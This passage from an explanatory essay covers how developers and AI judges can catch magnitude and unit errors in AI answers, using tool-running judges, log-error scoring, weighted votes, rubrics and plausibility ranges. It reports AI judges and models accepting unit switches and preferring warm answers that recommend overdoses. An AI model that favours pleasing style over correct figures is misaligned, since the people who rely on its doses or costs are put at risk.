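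The estimate is rough and doesn't apply directly to magnitude errors. Findeis and colleagues don't report results by size of error, and many of the errors may have been small. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, for example, one answer gives the tower eight storeys and the other nine. People would presumably have noticed a thousandfold error more often.

The system with tools and GPT-4o with the detailed prompt both did better than the annotators on these pairs. The annotators were not experts, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that limited time and fatigue may have held them back.

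### Training a judge to run code

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge to decide for itself when to run code. Their judge, TIR-Judge, reasons in words, writes a short Python program, reads the output, and can repeat this before it chooses. In training, it earned a reward for each judgement:

reward = correct × (0.1 + 0.9 × clean)

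"Correct" is 1 if the judge picked the right answer and 0 otherwise. "Clean" is 1 if the output followed the required format and the code ran without errors within three attempts. A right choice with broken code therefore earned 0.1, and a wrong choice earned nothing.

The training improved accuracy more than the tool did. On pairs with checkable answers, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 chose correctly 65.5% of the time without code, 65.7% with it, and 75.7% after the training. Without special training, code raised the accuracy of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 74.8% to 78.0%.

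Code helps a judge with calculations but does little to supply facts it doesn't know, such as the strength of steel. On RewardBench 2, where a judge picks the one good answer from a group, the best 8-billion-parameter version of TIR-Judge scored 84.1% on mathematics, ahead of the much larger Claude Opus 4 at 74.9%. On factual questions, it scored 64.8% to Claude's 82.7%.

Xu and colleagues also trained the judge to avoid code in conversations. For questions about safety or general helpfulness, "clean" could be 1 only if the judge used no tools. This was a sensible way to prevent pointless calls, and a version trained without code did slightly better on chat and safety. But a parent's question about paracetamol would probably fall into one of those categories, where the training would discourage the calculation that exposes an error in the dose.

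Nusrat's medical physics test showed that the strongest models now rarely need help with arithmetic. A judge built on one of them would gain mostly from looking things up, though a few lines of code could still catch the occasional misplaced decimal point.

### Units and other weak points of AI checkers

Models that calculate well may still have trouble with units. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first part of a worked solution and had them finish it. In one condition, the solution contained an arithmetic error. In another, it switched units, giving 8 × 30 minutes as 14,400 seconds instead of 240 minutes.

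| Change to the worked solution | Average accuracy with the original solution | Average accuracy with the changed solution |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 96.4% | 78.4% |
| Different unit | 94.8% | 86.2% |

Arithmetic errors did more damage on average than changes of unit. Larger models resisted arithmetic errors much better than small ones did, but their advantage was smaller with changes of unit. GPT-5.2 lost 7 percentage points after an arithmetic error and 8 after a change of unit. Gemini 3 Flash identified one arithmetic error as a typo and corrected it. GPT-4o-mini accepted a change of unit without comment and gave 9,600 seconds as its answer to a question about minutes.

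The loss from unit changes is probably overstated. The converted figures were correct, and many of the questions did not specify a unit, so some answers marked wrong may have been right in seconds. Only two of the 13 models, GPT-4o-mini and the small Ministral 3B, had statistically significant losses. The result may also not apply to AI judges, because the models were finishing a solution rather than looking for faults. Still, a judge that misses a change from minutes to seconds might also miss "kPa".

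AI judges may also look more reliable than they are because they agree with people about style. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) describes strong correlations with people's stylistic preferences as part of the appeal of AI judges, and treats grading correctness as a separate ability. A judge could match raters on thousands of ordinary pairs for stylistic reasons and still prefer the warm answer that recommends an overdose.

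Conventional software can also fail at this task. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a field test of hospital pharmacy systems using orders that exceeded published maximum doses. Only 40% of the systems detected a serious overdose of carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, for a four-year-old. Fewer than a third caught a potentially fatal overdose of methotrexate for a patient with rheumatoid arthritis. The hospitals were not a random sample, but the test shows that published dose limits don't protect patients if the software doesn't apply them.

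### Searching papers for errors

The multiplication error in the study of black plastic utensils led to the Black Spatula Project, an open group of volunteers who use language models to look for mistakes in scientific papers. They are testing how many errors the models can find, how serious those errors are, and which models and prompts work best. The errors they look for include numerical mistakes, faulty methods, unsupported conclusions and figures that contradict the text.

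The volunteers try out models on papers of their own choice and on a collection of withdrawn papers. They also recruit experts to verify what the models report. This last step is expensive, but it is hard to avoid when errors are rare. Suppose that a checker catches 90% of answers with a magnitude error and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one answer in 700 contains such an error, then out of 70,000 answers

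100 × 0.9 = 90 flags are right
69,900 × 0.01 = 699 flags are wrong

Only about one flag in nine is correct, even though the checker is excellent by the standards of most of these trials. Someone would have to examine 789 flags to find the 90 errors, which is far less work than reading 70,000 answers. But a developer who automatically penalized every flagged answer would mostly penalize correct ones.

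False alarms can also come from converting a paper from PDF to text, which the project warns may garble formulas. If "10^6" becomes "106", a checker could report a magnitude error that exists only in the converted text.

### Scoring the number directly

A more radical remedy is to check figures automatically instead of relying on raters to notice errors. If the developer knows that the right dose is 180 mg, a program can compare each answer with that figure. Xu and colleagues made some of TIR-Judge's training pairs this way. They had several models answer mathematical and scientific questions with known solutions, marked the answers automatically, and paired right ones with wrong ones. A developer could do the same for doses if a pharmacist supplied the correct figures.

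The program needs a tolerance, because a dose of 175 mg isn't a mistake. Hospital researchers often allow 10%. *The Use of PediSTAT Application by Paramedics Working in Saudi Arabia*, for instance, counts a dose as correct if it is within 10% of the reference. For the toddler, that range is 162 to 198 mg.

The program must also convert units before it compares numbers, or it would miss errors it is meant to catch. A program that extracts only "250" from the steel answer would accept 250 kPa as a match for 250 MPa, and it would accept $750 billion for the same reason.

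A simple tolerance treats all wrong answers alike, so 210 mg scores no better than 1,800 mg. Scoring by logarithmic error distinguishes them:

score = −|log10(stated value ÷ true value)|

| Dose in the answer | Within 10%? | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 180 mg | Yes | 0 |
| 210 mg | No | −0.07 |
| 360 mg | No | −0.3 |
| 1,800 mg | No | −1 |
| 18 mg | No | −1 |
| 180 g | No | −3 |

Squaring the error, as statisticians often do, would reward compromise between possible answers. Suppose that a model assigns a 60% probability to a dose of 180 mg and a 40% probability to 1,800 mg. With the squared error, its best answer is 180 × 10^0.4, or about 450 mg, which matches neither possibility. With the absolute error in the formula above, its best answer is 180 mg.

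Neither version of the score measures harm. The score deducts only 0.3 points for a doubled potassium dose, like those in Alomair's test, but a full point for a harmless tenfold error in a city's population. It also deducts the same amount for a tenth of the correct dose as for ten times that dose. For training on medical answers, a developer would want a different scale for each type of question.

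### Severity labels and rubrics

When raters do the judging, the developer can ask them to label serious errors and then give those judgements more weight. Whitfill and Slocum's amounts of money are a tested version of this idea, with modest gains. The main risk is that heavier votes also amplify false alarms. Suppose that a share d of raters notice the overdose, a share f wrongly object to the correct dose, and the rest judge the writing and prefer the wrong answer with probability q. If an objection to a dose counts as w votes, the right answer comes out ahead when

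w(d − f) > (2q − 1)(1 − d − f)

With q at 0.7, as before, this gives the share of raters who have to notice the overdose.

| Raters who wrongly object to the correct dose | An objection counts once | An objection counts ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29% | 4% |
| 7% | 32% | 10% |

The 7% is the false alarm rate of BeNEDect's participants. Even with these false alarms, the severity label reduces the required share by about two thirds. But no weight is large enough if more raters object to the correct dose than to the wrong one, which could happen when the correct dose looks unusual.

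Expert-written rubrics reduce this risk because they don't rely on the rater's knowledge. A rubric is a list of things that a good answer to a question must contain or avoid. A pharmacist could write "gives a single dose between 120 and 180 mg" for the question about the toddler, and a layman or an AI judge could then apply it. Writing the rubric takes time, but the developer can reuse it for every answer the model gives to that question.

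The chemotherapy experiment suggests that such items should give the rater something specific to compare. "Gives a safe dose" would not help the rater, just as the reminder to ask whether an order made sense did not help. If the item gives a range in milligrams, the rater only has to compare the answer's dose with that range. The armband instruction, which worked so well, also required only a comparison.

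A rubric can still favor a dangerous answer if all its items carry equal weight. With ten items, a warm and thorough answer that recommends an overdose could satisfy every item except the dose and score 9, while a curt answer with the right dose scores 7. The developer would then be training the model to prefer the overdose, even with a pharmacist's help. An answer that fails an item on a dangerous figure therefore has to lose, however well it does on the other items.

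### When there is no reference value

Many questions have no single right figure. Nobody can look up the cost of a programme that exists only as a proposal, and experts often disagree about difficult doses. A developer can still set a range and reject figures outside it. If the lowest plausible value is L and the highest is U, the range is certain to expose an error of a factor k, in either direction, only when

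U ÷ L < k

The clinicians in Hambrick and colleagues' study supported 80 to 120 mg of meropenem per kilogram a day for the toddler with failing kidneys. The top of that range is only 1.5 times the bottom, so any tenfold error would fall outside it, as would many twofold errors. Experts who disagree can therefore still catch an error, as long as their disagreement is much smaller than the error.

Costs are usually less certain. If similar programmes have cost between $100 million and $5 billion, a fiftyfold range, checking against that range would catch $750 billion written for $750 million but miss $4 billion written for $400 million. A very loose limit can miss even a thousandfold error. A rule that no programme may cost more than the government's whole budget would have caught the Pakistani auditors' 375 trillion rupees but not the $750 billion, because the US government spends roughly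 $7 trillion a year.

A range is of little use for long-term forecasts and other questions on which informed estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. For these questions, a rater or an AI judge can check only whether the answer's figures agree with each other, for example whether the yearly costs add up to the total.
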